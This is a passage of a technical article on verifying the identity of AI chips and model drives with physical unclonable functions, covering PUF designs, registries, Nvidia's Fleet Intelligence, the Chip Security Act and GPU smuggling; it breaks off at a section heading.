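# Verifying AI chips and model files by unclonable physical markers, without a central database

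## What a physical marker is for, and what a central database does

A physical marker is a structure, already in an object or added to it, that lets someone tell that object apart from others of the same kind. A good marker is easy to read and hard to copy. Manufacturing often leaves such structures by chance. No two sheets of paper have the same pattern of fibres, and no two chips from one production line have exactly the same delays in their wires and transistors.

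The objects that matter most in AI governance are the chips that train and run large models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the files or drives that hold the trained models. Governments that restrict chip exports need to know where the chips end up, and so would states or companies that agreed to limit how they use them. Most systems for checking markers depend on a central database kept by one trusted party. This is a problem because those with the strongest reasons to check each other's chips are often the least likely to trust the same party.

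Suppose an operator in Malaysia declares a data centre with 10,000 GPUs of a certain model, and an inspector has to confirm it. The inspector can count 10,000 modules with the right labels, but some may be decoys, with cheap boards in the right housing. In others, the operator may have swapped the main chip for an older one. Some may be genuine but borrowed for the week from another site, while the chips that belong here run in a country to which the exporter could not have sold them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says that a shell company or distributor usually imports smuggled GPUs legally into Malaysia or another third country. The chips then go on to China under new labels, and the shell company disappears. The shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000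 at a time.

### Why a serial number or a stored key is not enough

A serial number, whether printed on the module or readable by software, identifies a chip but doesn't prove that it is genuine, because anyone who can read the number can put it on another chip. Yu and Devadas, in *Pervasive, Dynamic Authentication of Physical Items*, describe what happens when a server tracks such numbers. A counterfeiter reads the number of a genuine product and programs it into a copy. When the server receives scans of both, it can't tell them apart and can only mark both as suspect. Magnetic-stripe credit cards had the same weakness, so a customer whose card might have been cloned had to give up the genuine card too.

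A secret key works better. The maker writes a random key into the chip's memory and keeps a copy. To check the chip, the verifier sends a new random number, the chip combines it with the key, and the verifier does the same calculation and compares the results. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded answer because each check uses a different number.

All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. In *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002) divide attacks into invasive ones, which remove the package and layers of the chip, and non-invasive ones, such as working out the key from the power the chip draws while it computes. IBM built a cryptographic coprocessor inside an enclosure that senses tampering and reacts to it, but Gassend and colleagues consider this grade of tamper resistance expensive and difficult.

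The problem is worse for AI chips than for bank cards, because the likely attacker is the chip's own owner. A holder (the party that has the marked object and may want to deceive the verifier) can keep a chip in a laboratory for months and ruin several while trying to extract a key. A cheap board with one extracted key could then answer as if it were an expensive GPU while the real one worked elsewhere.

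### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, can replace the stored key. It is an object whose random structure turns inputs into outputs that no other object reproduces, not even one from the same maker. The verifier's chosen input is called the challenge, and the measured output is called the response.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea. Ravikanth Pappu and colleagues published an optical version in 2002 under the name "physical one-way functions". Their token was a small piece of clear resin full of tiny glass spheres. Laser light scatters from sphere to sphere through the resin and comes out as a speckled pattern, and changing the beam's angle produces a quite different pattern. The angle is the challenge and the speckle pattern is the response. To copy the token, a forger would have to put every sphere in the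 same position as in the original.

In the same year, Gassend and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary silicon. They found the older name confusing because these objects do not fit the standard meaning of a one-way function, so they called them "physical random functions". They kept the abbreviation PUF, for "physical unclonable function", partly because it is easier to pronounce.

Gassend and colleagues' definition requires that the device evaluate the function quickly and be hard to characterise. An attacker who has made a feasible number of plausible measurements of the device, and no longer has access to it, should know almost nothing about the response to a randomly chosen challenge. "Feasible" means that the number of measurements grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the device. "Plausible" refers to current measuring techniques, which Gassend and colleagues expected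 to improve, so an object that meets the definition now may fail it later.

They treat resistance to copying as a separate property, and call a type of PUF "manufacturer resistant" if nobody, including the factory, can feasibly produce two identical specimens. With such a PUF, a verifier does not have to trust the manufacturer not to duplicate a chip and give the copy to a favoured customer.

The silicon version uses differences in delay. Yu and Devadas describe the first custom circuit from MIT, the arbiter PUF. An electrical signal travels down two matched paths at once. The paths run through 64 stages, and at each stage one bit of the challenge decides whether they continue straight or cross over. A latch at the end registers which signal arrived first and outputs a one or a zero. Because the paths are matched by design, the result depends on small manufacturing variations. Gassend and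 colleagues put the random variation in delay between chips at 5 per cent or more, and estimated that a forger who wanted to imitate a chip in software would need to know its delays to within 0.01 per cent. In experiments on field-programmable gate arrays, which users can rewire after purchase, they could tell individual chips apart despite considerable changes in the environment. Software imitation has since proved easier than they expected, as researchers have trained machine-learning models to predict the responses of several such circuits.

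### Enrolment and later checking

A check involves a holder, an issuer and a verifier. The issuer, often the manufacturer, enrols the marker and vouches for the object. The verifier checks whether the object is the one it is said to be. The issuer and verifier usually communicate through a central registry, a database in which one trusted party keeps the enrolment data and the status of each object.

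Before a chip leaves the factory, the issuer applies, say, 1,000 random challenges to it and records the responses. This first trusted measurement is called enrolment. The issuer files the 1,000 pairs in the registry under the chip's serial number, so the number tells the verifier which record to open. Two years later, the inspector in Malaysia reads the number, and the registry picks an unused challenge from that record. The inspector applies it to the chip and sends back the response. The registry accepts the chip if the new response is close enough to the recorded one. The match need not be exact because temperature and voltage flip a few bits at each reading. The registry then deletes the pair, because anyone who intercepted the exchange now knows the response.

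Gassend and colleagues note that the registry needs only a small sample of all possible challenges, but must keep that sample secret, because security depends on the attacker not knowing which challenges will come. They also note that the sample can run out, in which case the owner may have to return the chip to the authority for new measurements. This would be difficult for a GPU installed on another continent.

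For circuits like the arbiter PUF, Yu and Devadas describe a way to store less data. At the factory, the issuer reads the chip's raw outputs, fits a mathematical model of its delays to them, and then permanently disables access to those outputs. The registry stores the model, which is in effect a working software copy of the marker, and uses it to compute the right response to any challenge. The storage needed for each chip therefore stays the same however often someone checks the chip.

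### The four jobs of a registry

An inspector's single query to a registry relies on four services. The registry supplies the expected response, confirms the object's origin, shows that no object is counted twice, and records each object's current status. A scheme described as needing no database may replace only one of these services and still need a registry for the other three.

The most visible function of a central database is to supply the expected response. When an inspector challenges a chip, it returns a string of a few hundred bits. Every chip returns some string, so the string is evidence only if the inspector can compare it with the one the issuer recorded from the same challenge.

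Random structure also carries no information about who made an object. If a holder puts an older GPU in a newer model's housing and carefully measures its responses, the readings will still be stable and unique, and they will match the holder's records every time. A registry can establish origin only if it links those readings to the issuer's statement that the chip left the factory as a particular model. A certificate from the manufacturer can provide the same link.

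An operator can get chips counted twice without forging anything. If it has 5,000 chips and declares two sites of 5,000 each, it can move the chips between inspections, and every one will pass as genuine at both sites. A relay is more convenient. A decoy at the second site passes the challenge to the genuine chip at the first and returns its answer. A registry can detect the moved chips if it logs the time and place of each check and the same chip appears in two data centres. It can detect a relay only if checks at the two sites happen at the same moment or if something else ties the response to the place.

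A physical marker does not show a chip's current status. If thieves steal a pallet of GPUs, the markers do not change, and each chip still passes verification. So does a chip whose export licence the government has revoked. Only a record that someone keeps up to date can show that a genuine chip is in the wrong hands.

The expected response and the origin are fixed at manufacture, so an issuer can in principle record and sign them once and send the record with the chip. Location, ownership and legal status change afterwards, often because of people who want to hide the change, and no factory document can cover them. It is therefore harder to replace a registry for keeping the count and the status than for storing the expected response and the origin.

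### Why the parties may refuse a single registry

A registry is reliable only if its keeper secures it. Someone who steals a table of challenges and responses can answer every challenge in it, and someone who steals a software model of the marker may be able to answer any challenge without having the chip. After such a theft, it no longer helps that the marker is hard to copy.

The keeper can also alter the records. An insider could add 500 chips that do not exist or delete 500 that an ally has smuggled, and a verifier with no other source would not notice. Yu and Devadas describe an attack on systems with public identifiers that requires no insider. The attacker submits a purely electronic scan of a genuine product's identifier with a false location. When a shop later scans the real product, the server has a record of it elsewhere and may treat it as a counterfeit.

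More simply, the keeper can refuse to answer in a dispute, and a foreign owner's chips then lose their proof of authenticity when it matters. Even an honest and punctual keeper learns who holds which chips and where, because a useful registry records this. That information reveals a company's research capacity, and for a government it may be a military secret.

Some of this unease is on record, mainly from opponents of American chip-tracking legislation. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a mandate to track exported chips would look like growing US government control over American AI products and raise doubts about their privacy and reliability. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks could weaken the chips themselves, for allied countries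 as well as the United States. These are critics' predictions, and neither shows that any buyer has turned away. The objection hardly needs evidence between rivals, because it is difficult to imagine China accepting a registry in the United States, or the reverse.

### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

As of late 2026, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has the closest thing to a working registry of them. In December 2025 it presented the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor their GPUs' temperature, power use and faults. Nvidia stressed at the time that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware or kill switch.

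The released version, which Nvidia described in May 2026, also checks whether each GPU is authentic. A small program on the customer's machine collects measurements that the GPU has signed with credentials traceable to Nvidia, and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On older Hopper chips, the tool offers only monitoring.

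On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. A vice president of International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would gladly promise to install the tool if this helped customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

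Nvidia supplies the expected values, vouches for the origin of the chips, and hosts both the inventory and the results of the checks. An auditor who relies on the tool is therefore trusting the company whose sales are under audit. The program also reports only on machines where the customer has installed it, so it has no record of a chip that went missing before installation. The site visits are partly meant to address this gap, or should be.

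The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would let the Commerce Department keep its own registry of the location and current end-user of every covered chip. The bill also calls for location verification on exported AI chips and would oblige licence holders to report credible signs of diversion or tampering. A House committee approved the companion bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025).

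Representative Bill Huizenga then drafted a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the government record and allows more mechanisms, including on-site audits, periodic attestations by a reliable company, and signals to the chip from servers at known locations. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The limit on physical changes favours markers already in a chip over any that a manufacturer would have to add.

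In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could comply, according to Infobae. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The new rule for neoclouds makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least in software.

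The Act is not yet law. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence package, with minimal changes. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

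Neither the tool nor the law settles how to verify a responding chip's identity. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists chip location verification and tamper-resistant hardware among the field's open problems. Both bear on making a chip's identity hard to spoof, because a location check only locates whichever device holds the right credentials, and a holder who can extract those credentials can move them to another device.

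## Choosing the marker and fixing it to the object

A marker can be random structure that manufacturing left in the chip, or random structure added later. A GPU already has memory cells that start up in a pattern particular to that chip, circuits with small timing differences, and surfaces with microscopic grain and scratches. These features require no change to the hardware, so they suit chips already in service, but nobody designed them to be read. An added marker, such as a spot of ink full of particles or a foil around the circuit board, can be easy to read and can be made of a material that breaks on removal. However, someone has to attach it, and someone else may be able to detach it.

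A marker identifies only the part that carries it, and a GPU in a data centre has many parts. The manufacturer seals the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, in a package with its memory and solders the package to a circuit board. The board goes into a server tray, and the tray into a rack. A holder can take the assembly apart at any of these joints and substitute a different part.

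### Electrical variation in silicon

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory inside processors. Each cell contains two small circuits in a loop, and each circuit outputs the opposite of its input, so the loop has two stable states, which stand for 0 and 1. When the power comes on, the cell holds no data and settles into one of these states. *Implementation of password manager with sram-based physical unclonable function* (2020) explains that random mismatches between transistors, created during manufacture, tip some cells towards 0 and others towards 1 at every start. The pattern across thousands of cells identifies the chip. Cells with hardly any mismatch are unpredictable and make the reading noisy. *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram* (2024) uses the size of a cell's imbalance to predict how reliable it will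 be.

Nvidia's GPUs contain a great deal of SRAM, and *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015) tested the SRAM in the GTX 295, an old consumer graphics card. A small program copied the start-up contents of the card's shared memory to ordinary memory, where the host computer could read them. It recovered 490,800 of the 491,520 bytes in each GPU. The pattern was similar but not identical after each restart, even when the researchers had overwritten the memory, and a different card of the same model produced a different pattern. So a GPU can have a usable marker of this kind without hardware changes. On a current data-centre chip, this method would work only if the manufacturer's firmware left the memory uncleared at start-up and let a program read it.

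Wang, Yona and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown*, cite an SRAM design that has to correct an error rate of 15 per cent across temperatures and voltages. They used permanent damage to transistors as a steadier marker. A very thin insulating layer of oxide lies under a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it. Under too much voltage, trapped charges build up in the oxide until they form a conducting path, which is called soft breakdown. If the current then heats the spot enough, the oxide melts, which is called hard breakdown. In both cases, the current leaking through the oxide can rise about a hundredfold.

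Wang and colleagues caused this damage in two ways. First, they used the plasma that etches the chip in the factory, which charges exposed metal lines as if they were antennas. Design rules normally protect the transistors by limiting the ratio of exposed metal to gate oxide, and they deliberately exceeded the limit by a few hundred to a few thousand times. Nobody can predict how much charge a particular line will collect, or therefore which oxides will fail. Second, they applied 5.5 volts to the gates for ten seconds after manufacture. To read a bit, the circuit connects the oxide in series with a 10-megaohm resistor. A broken oxide conducts and lifts the output above half the supply voltage, while an intact one leaves it below.

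Wang and colleagues measured 99 test chips from a 65-nanometre production line, at 25 and 100 °C and at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 volts. All 2,871 bits from the plasma method stayed the same under all six conditions. But the plasma broke only between 0 and 16 per cent of the oxides, depending on the design, so nearly every bit was a zero and a forger could guess most of them. Wang and colleagues propose combining several oxides into a single bit, which is a one if any of them has failed. With 11 oxides that each fail with a probability of 5.1 per cent, the chance that the combined bit is a zero is (1 − 0.051)¹¹, about 56 per cent.

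Voltage stress broke between 50 and 65 per cent of the oxides, which is close to ideal, and reduced stability very little. Compared with a reference reading at 25 °C and 1 volt, the error rate over 2,376 bits was 0.04 per cent at 0.8 volts and 0.12 per cent at 1.2 volts. At 100 °C it was 0.08 per cent at every voltage. The highest rate is about three unstable bits, which a majority vote over repeated readings can correct.

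Noise also weakens security, because a verifier who tolerates errors will accept a forger's guess that is nearly right. For an unbiased response of n bits with error probability p, Wang and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs on average about 2 to the power n(1 − H(p)) guesses, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With 128 bits and an error rate of 0.12 per cent, that is about 2¹²⁶ guesses. At 15 per cent it falls to about 2⁵⁰, few enough for a computer to try if it can test them offline. The steadier marker also takes less space on the chip. For 19 bits, the circuit with voltage stress takes about 12,300 square micrometres, while the error correction for the SRAM design takes about 54,000.

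The tests covered heat and voltage but not years of use, and the 65-nanometre process is much older than those used to make AI chips. Copying the marker would still be hard, because an oxide with soft breakdown looks much like an intact one under an electron microscope. An attacker could also break more oxides by stressing the gates again, but could not choose which ones.

SRAM cells and broken oxides give one fixed string of bits, unlike the arbiter PUF, which has a response for each of a vast number of challenges. Anyone who learns the bits can repeat them, so the chip keeps them inside, derives a secret key from them at start-up, and answers challenges with the key. The chip doesn't have to store the key while the power is off, so an attacker can't find it by scanning the unpowered memory. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out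 that when the chip uses the key, it still travels through wires and registers, where an attacker could read it with fine probes or a laser.

Markers like these are already on sale for AI data centres. PUFsecurity (2026), a chip-security company, announced in October that its silicon PUF had passed an independent assessment of its resistance to physical attacks. The PUF supplies the secret identity for chips that follow Caliptra, an open design meant to give every chip in a cloud server an identity that others can verify. ASPEED, which makes server management chips, has built the PUF into its products. A marker in a management chip identifies only that chip, so a holder could replace the GPU on the same board without disturbing the marker.

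### Particles and surfaces that light can read

Pappu's resin token needed a laser at a precise angle, but several newer optical markers are flat and work with a camera. SciTechDaily's *This Invisible Invention Could End Counterfeiting for Good* (2026) describes one from the University of Copenhagen, a transparent mark one millimetre square. The ink contains microscopic particles that settle at random as it dries, and an ordinary smartphone can scan the mark. Royal Copenhagen, a porcelain maker, already uses it to track its products to the customer. The system still compares each scan with a record in a digital database, according to The Brighter Side of News' *University of Copenhagen invention could bring an end to counterfeiting*.

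An object's own surface can serve as the marker, without ink. Alitheon, an American company, photographs a part at high resolution and uses the microscopic features of its surface as a fingerprint. Its chief executive, Roei Ganzarski, told Taiwan's Central News Agency in December 2026 that chipmakers should photograph individual chips this way, and that Alitheon already works with some institutions to check every motherboard that enters their data centres. The interview, UDN's *防堵晶片換標籤走私漏洞 專家：台廠應導入機器視覺識別機制* (2026), gives no error rates, and Ganzarski has a commercial interest in the product.

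### The Purdue gold-particle study

*Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses* (Wilson, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an optical marker designed specifically for chips. The main concern was that heat, scraping and humidity alter a marker's pattern over the years. In Purdue University's *Purdue deep-learning innovation secures semiconductors against counterfeit chips*, Alexander Kildishev, whose team did the work, calls telling such ageing from tampering a significant challenge. The team's neural network, RAPTOR, compares an old and a new reading and classifies the change as ageing or tampering.

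To make the marker, the team put a drop of water containing gold particles 75 nanometres across on clean silicon and let it dry. They read it with a dark-field microscope, which collects only scattered light, so the particles appear as bright spots on a black background. At 1,500× magnification, an image covers about 88 by 66 micrometres, roughly the width of a hair, and contains 79 spots on average.

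Software finds the position and radius of each spot and calculates the distance between every pair. For spots i and j at positions rᵢ and rⱼ, the distance is Dᵢⱼ = |rᵢ − rⱼ|. These distances form a distance matrix, which is the marker's signature. The matrix doesn't change when the sample turns or shifts under the microscope, so the inspector need not line the sample up exactly. The issuer stores the matrix in a reference database. At a later check, RAPTOR takes the 56 largest spots from each reading, matches old spots to new ones by radius, and classifies the difference as natural or malicious.

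The team simulated all the ageing and tampering on a computer. They expanded 40 real microscope images to 10,000 to train the software that finds the spots, but generated random particle positions to test RAPTOR itself. They simulated natural wear by moving each particle a random distance, typically 5 per cent of the image width, which they consider worse than real wear. They simulated tampering with random movements of between 3.5 and 10 per cent, together with a tear that pushed the particles apart. The simulated attacker then filled the tear with new particles at the original density, which defeats any test that measures only the average distance between particles. The team also rotated and shifted the patterns to imitate imprecise imaging.

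RAPTOR classified 97.6 per cent of the cases correctly. The best conventional method, which averages the distance from each old particle to the nearest new one, reached 91.2 per cent. An earlier study had reported 100 per cent for a similar method under easier conditions. Two other standard methods scored 54.9 and 58.2 per cent, little better than guessing.

The 80-millisecond reading time is how long a graphics card takes to judge 1,000 pairs of matrices already in its memory. Finding the spots in 1,000 images takes another 27 milliseconds, and measuring them takes 250. These figures leave out the slow part of an inspection, which is getting a chip under a microscope and focusing on the right place.

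The test conditions were also easier than those in a data centre in other ways. The team did not heat or scrape a real marker, try to forge one, or move one to another chip. The particles lay on bare silicon, not in a finished package under a cooler. Wilson and colleagues call for more work on materials and on kinds of tampering they did not foresee. The 97.6 per cent figure is the best average that RAPTOR reached during validation, and it combines false acceptances and false rejections. If both error rates were 2.4 per cent, an inspection of 10,000 untouched GPUs would raise about 240 false alarms. The team has not published its code, so a foreign verifier would have to trust Purdue's software or write a substitute.

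Later work has tried to make random patterns faster or to build them into the chip. *Laser-Scrawled Random Plasmonic Metasurface in Nanoseconds for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2026) presents random metal surfaces that a laser produces in nanoseconds, and its developers consider the cost suitable for mass production. *Noise-limited secret key agreement with twin optical physically unclonable functions* (2026) cites a 2026 optical marker by Kwak, Moon and colleagues that can be reconfigured with light. An issuer could reconfigure such a marker to give a chip a new identity, but a holder might be able to do so too.

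Chips that process light can have optical markers of their own. *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint* (2026) concerns processors that compute with light, so it doesn't apply directly to GPUs. *Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes filling unused areas of photonic chips with tiny pillars that reflect particular colours, with no extra manufacturing steps. Fabricated samples agreed well with simulations. But the samples differ because the designer chose different pillar sizes and spacings, so the factory could presumably make the same pattern again, and the verifier would have to trust it not to.

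### Patterns in seals and enclosures

Some markers surround the object. An early type coats the die, and the chip measures the coating from the inside to detect damage. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes a larger version, a foil around a whole circuit board with two layers of electrodes and two layers of shielding. Small manufacturing variations affect the capacitance between the electrodes, which is how much charge they hold at a given voltage, and the device computes a key from the capacitances. A device in this foil can be completely off, for instance during shipping, whereas older tamper-sensing envelopes need constant power.

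*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that cutting through the foil changes its capacitances, so the device can no longer compute its key and loses every secret that the key protected. A verifier therefore doesn't need a record of the raw readings. It sends the device a random number, which only a device with an intact foil can sign. The verifier still needs a trustworthy list of which signing key belongs to which device.

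The weak point is how much deviation the device tolerates. Temperature and humidity also change the capacitances, so the device has to correct small deviations before it computes the key. If it corrects too much, an attacker can drill a fine hole without losing the key, but if it corrects too little, hot weather destroys the device's secrets.

For larger objects, *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a metal case with antennas inside. Radio waves bounce off everything in the case, so a probe entering it should change the signal the antennas receive. A few antennas can cover a space with a complicated shape, such as the inside of a server. Petrie and Aarne caution that tests so far have used only metal probes.

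*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting an AI chip, its memory and a small auditing processor inside one sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne's technical companion report distinguishes tamper-evident enclosures, which show an inspector afterwards that someone has opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which detect an attack as it happens and erase keys or destroy the chip. A PUF in the enclosure wall falls between the two, because damaging it destroys the key derived from it, even without a battery. Computing the key may take seconds, however, so Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors that react within milliseconds.

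They think a state could probably get through the best enclosures available today, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate. For a verifier counting chips, the number of successful attacks matters more than whether one is possible. They argue that even simple seals and cameras would make it difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre unnoticed.

### Moving a genuine marker to another object

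In March 2026, US prosecutors accused three men of diverting servers with restricted GPUs to China. According to the indictment, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had already shipped the real servers and set out thousands of non-working replicas when inspectors came to look for the servers in Southeast Asia. Before a Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera allegedly recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they put on the replicas and their boxes. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

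The trick would have worked just as well if each sticker had contained a random pattern that nobody could copy, because a genuine marker still gives the right response when it is on the wrong object. Ganzarski makes the same point about barcodes, radio tags and other labels, which he describes as proxies for the product.

A marker can be designed to break when someone removes it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built its programme *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* around the dielet, a tiny chip that sits in the package of a larger chip. Unpowered sensors on the dielet record attempts to desolder, open or image the larger chip, and its fragile construction prevents anyone from taking it out whole. *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, by Freifeld and Chaparala of Draper, an engineering laboratory in the programme, describes parts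 that destroy themselves when someone tries to open, remove or transfer them by standard methods. An attacker may still find a non-standard method. Fragile labels have failed in this way before, because a patient attacker can loosen them gently or with a solvent and can sometimes repair the damage.

In *A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the glue between a chip and a product as the marker. They mix metal particles about 300 micrometres across into the glue and use it to attach a chip of about four square millimetres. A reader sends radio waves at 263 gigahertz to the chip, which directs them through its silicon into the glue, where they scatter, and sends part of the scattered signal back. The chip repeats this over 16 paths to build up a fingerprint. In MIT's *This tiny, tamper-proof ID tag can authenticate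 almost anything*, Ruonan Han, one of the developers, compares the particles to pieces of mirror and explains that peeling the chip off and reattaching it destroys the pattern.

With a neural network that compared readings, the group reached an accuracy of 99.34 per cent on 153 test pairs, which means a single mistake. They acknowledge that they need more data. The experiment also stopped short of a real transplant. They pressed one chip against interchangeable samples of glue, so they showed that different patterns give different readings, but not that a careful thief with a solvent would fail. The reader has to be about 4 centimetres away, which is awkward in a full rack. (Members of the same group have since made pairs of chips that share one fingerprint, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chip-Processing Method Could Assist Cryptography Schemes to Keep Data Secure*.)

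A marker in a joint protects only that joint. If the tag is glued to a server's case, the glue shows only that the tag is still on the same case, and the holder can replace everything inside. If the tag is on the metal lid of a GPU package, the holder can move the lid and tag together to another chip. The marker has to cross the joint that the holder would separate to swap the part being verified. For an export inspector, that is the connection to the die, because the die does the computing. A marker made of the die's own transistors has no such joint, so the holder can't move it without moving the die.

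A storage drive holding a trained model is harder to verify with a physical marker than an AI chip. A particle mark on the case stays intact if someone replaces the memory chips inside, and an SRAM pattern in the drive's controller identifies only the controller. Both markers still pass verification if someone overwrites the model files or copies them elsewhere.

### Heat, access and chips already sold

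Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne, so a heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate covers the top of the package. To photograph the package or put it under a microscope, an inspector must first shut down the machine and remove the cooler, and do this for each of 10,000 chips. A marker at the edge of the board is easier to see, but it identifies the board rather than the chip. An electrical marker in the die needs no line of sight, which is a strong argument for it.

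Heat also wears markers out. Physics World's *AI-assisted photonic detector identifies fake semiconductor chips* notes that optical tags can degrade at high temperatures and can be rubbed off packaging, by accident or on purpose. Oxide breakdown has the best published results among the markers here, with stable readings at 100 °C, but only in short laboratory measurements. Glue, foil and gold particles would have to survive years of a GPU heating and cooling, which the studies of RAPTOR and the glue tag did not test.

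Enclosures must also let heat out. A layer between the chip and the cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure contains the cooler too, it needs openings for air or pipes. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing the air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path inwards, with radio sensing to detect changes to the foam. Alternatively, they suggest a closed liquid loop that transfers its heat at the enclosure wall. A larger enclosure, around a tray or a rack, is easier to design and fits more kinds of chip, but it is more likely to contain a part that fails, and technicians should not open it for repairs. Spare chips inside would help, but they would add to the cost. The largest enclosure would be the data centre itself, for which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that passes through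 the gates.

New markers in the die would take roughly four to eight years to phase in, from the day the manufacturer starts work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Until then, verifiers depend on structure that chips already have or on markers added later. DARPA intended its dielet for both new and existing parts, at a target cost of less than a cent each.

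A marker added after sale establishes identity only from the day of enrolment, so an older die that was already under the lid would pass every later check of the marker. Retrofitting therefore works best when combined with a check of what the chip is, such as a performance test or the manufacturer's credentials.

For GPUs already in data centres, the die's own electrical structure looks like the best marker, provided the manufacturer makes a reading of it available. It can be read with the cooler in place, and a thief can't peel it off. A seal or enclosure can then protect the connection between the die and everything around it.

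| Marker | What it identifies | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM start-up pattern | Die | Already present; software can read it under the cooler | Noisy; depends on the manufacturer's firmware | Yes, if the firmware allows it |
| Oxide breakdown | Die | At most 0.12% errors in tests; hard to see or copy | Needs a new chip design; no data on ageing | No |
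| Photographed surface | Package or board | No change to the hardware | Needs a clear view; no published error rates from Alitheon | Yes |
| Gold particles (RAPTOR) | The surface they dry on | Cheap to make; very hard to copy | Needs a microscope; only simulated tampering | Possibly, with the cooler off |
| Tag with particles in the glue | The joint between tag and object | Removal should destroy the pattern | Small test without a real transplant; 4 cm range | Yes |
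| Fragile dielet | Package | Breaks on removal; target cost under a cent | May not resist unusual removal methods | Yes, by design |
| Coating or foil with a PUF | Die or board, and what is inside | Protects the device even without power | Hard to cool and repair; must tolerate some change | Foil possibly, coating hardly |
| Case with radio sensing | Tray or server | Covers a large space with few antennas | Tests with metal probes only; repairs disturb it | Possibly |

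## Reading a marker: challenge, response and the decision to accept

To check a marker, the verifier must decide how many wrong bits to allow in a noisy reading and know whether a forger could predict the responses.

### The basic protocol

The inspector's check in Malaysia followed a "basic protocol", which *An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA* (Spenke, Breithaupt and Plaga, 2016) compares to checking a person's fingerprint. At enrolment, the issuer sends the chip random challenges and records its responses. The verifier later sends one of the recorded challenges that has not yet been used, and accepts the chip if its response differs from the recorded one by no more than a set number of bits. The verifier then deletes that challenge and its response from the record.

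The challenges have to be random because a holder who could guess them would measure the answers in advance and load them onto a decoy.

Deleting a challenge-response pair after use prevents replay, in which a fake returns a recorded answer to a repeated challenge. The verifier has to delete the pair even after a failed check, because the holder now knows the challenge and can measure the right response later. A fresh challenge does not stop a relay, though, in which a fake forwards the challenge to the genuine chip, which can be in another building, and returns its answer.

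An arbiter PUF produces only one bit per challenge, so a useful response combines the bits from many challenges. Spenke and colleagues used 100 challenges for a 100-bit "fingerprint", at about 10 microseconds each. Yu and Devadas describe a small circuit that expands one starting value into a series of challenges and joins the resulting bits. One registry entry can therefore stand for hundreds of one-bit challenge-response pairs, and an eavesdropper who knows the design learns all of them from a single check.

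### Markers with few challenges and markers with many

Researchers call a marker with few challenges a weak PUF, and one with a vast number a strong PUF. In *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (2013), Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues stress that the names don't mean one is better than the other.

The start-up pattern of SRAM is a weak PUF, so the chip has to keep the pattern inside and derive a key from it.

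An arbiter PUF with 64 stages is a strong PUF, with 2⁶⁴ possible challenges. Measuring the responses to all of them, at 10 microseconds each, would take about six million years. The chip can therefore send its responses in the open, as long as nobody can predict the others from those already seen.

### How many wrong bits to allow

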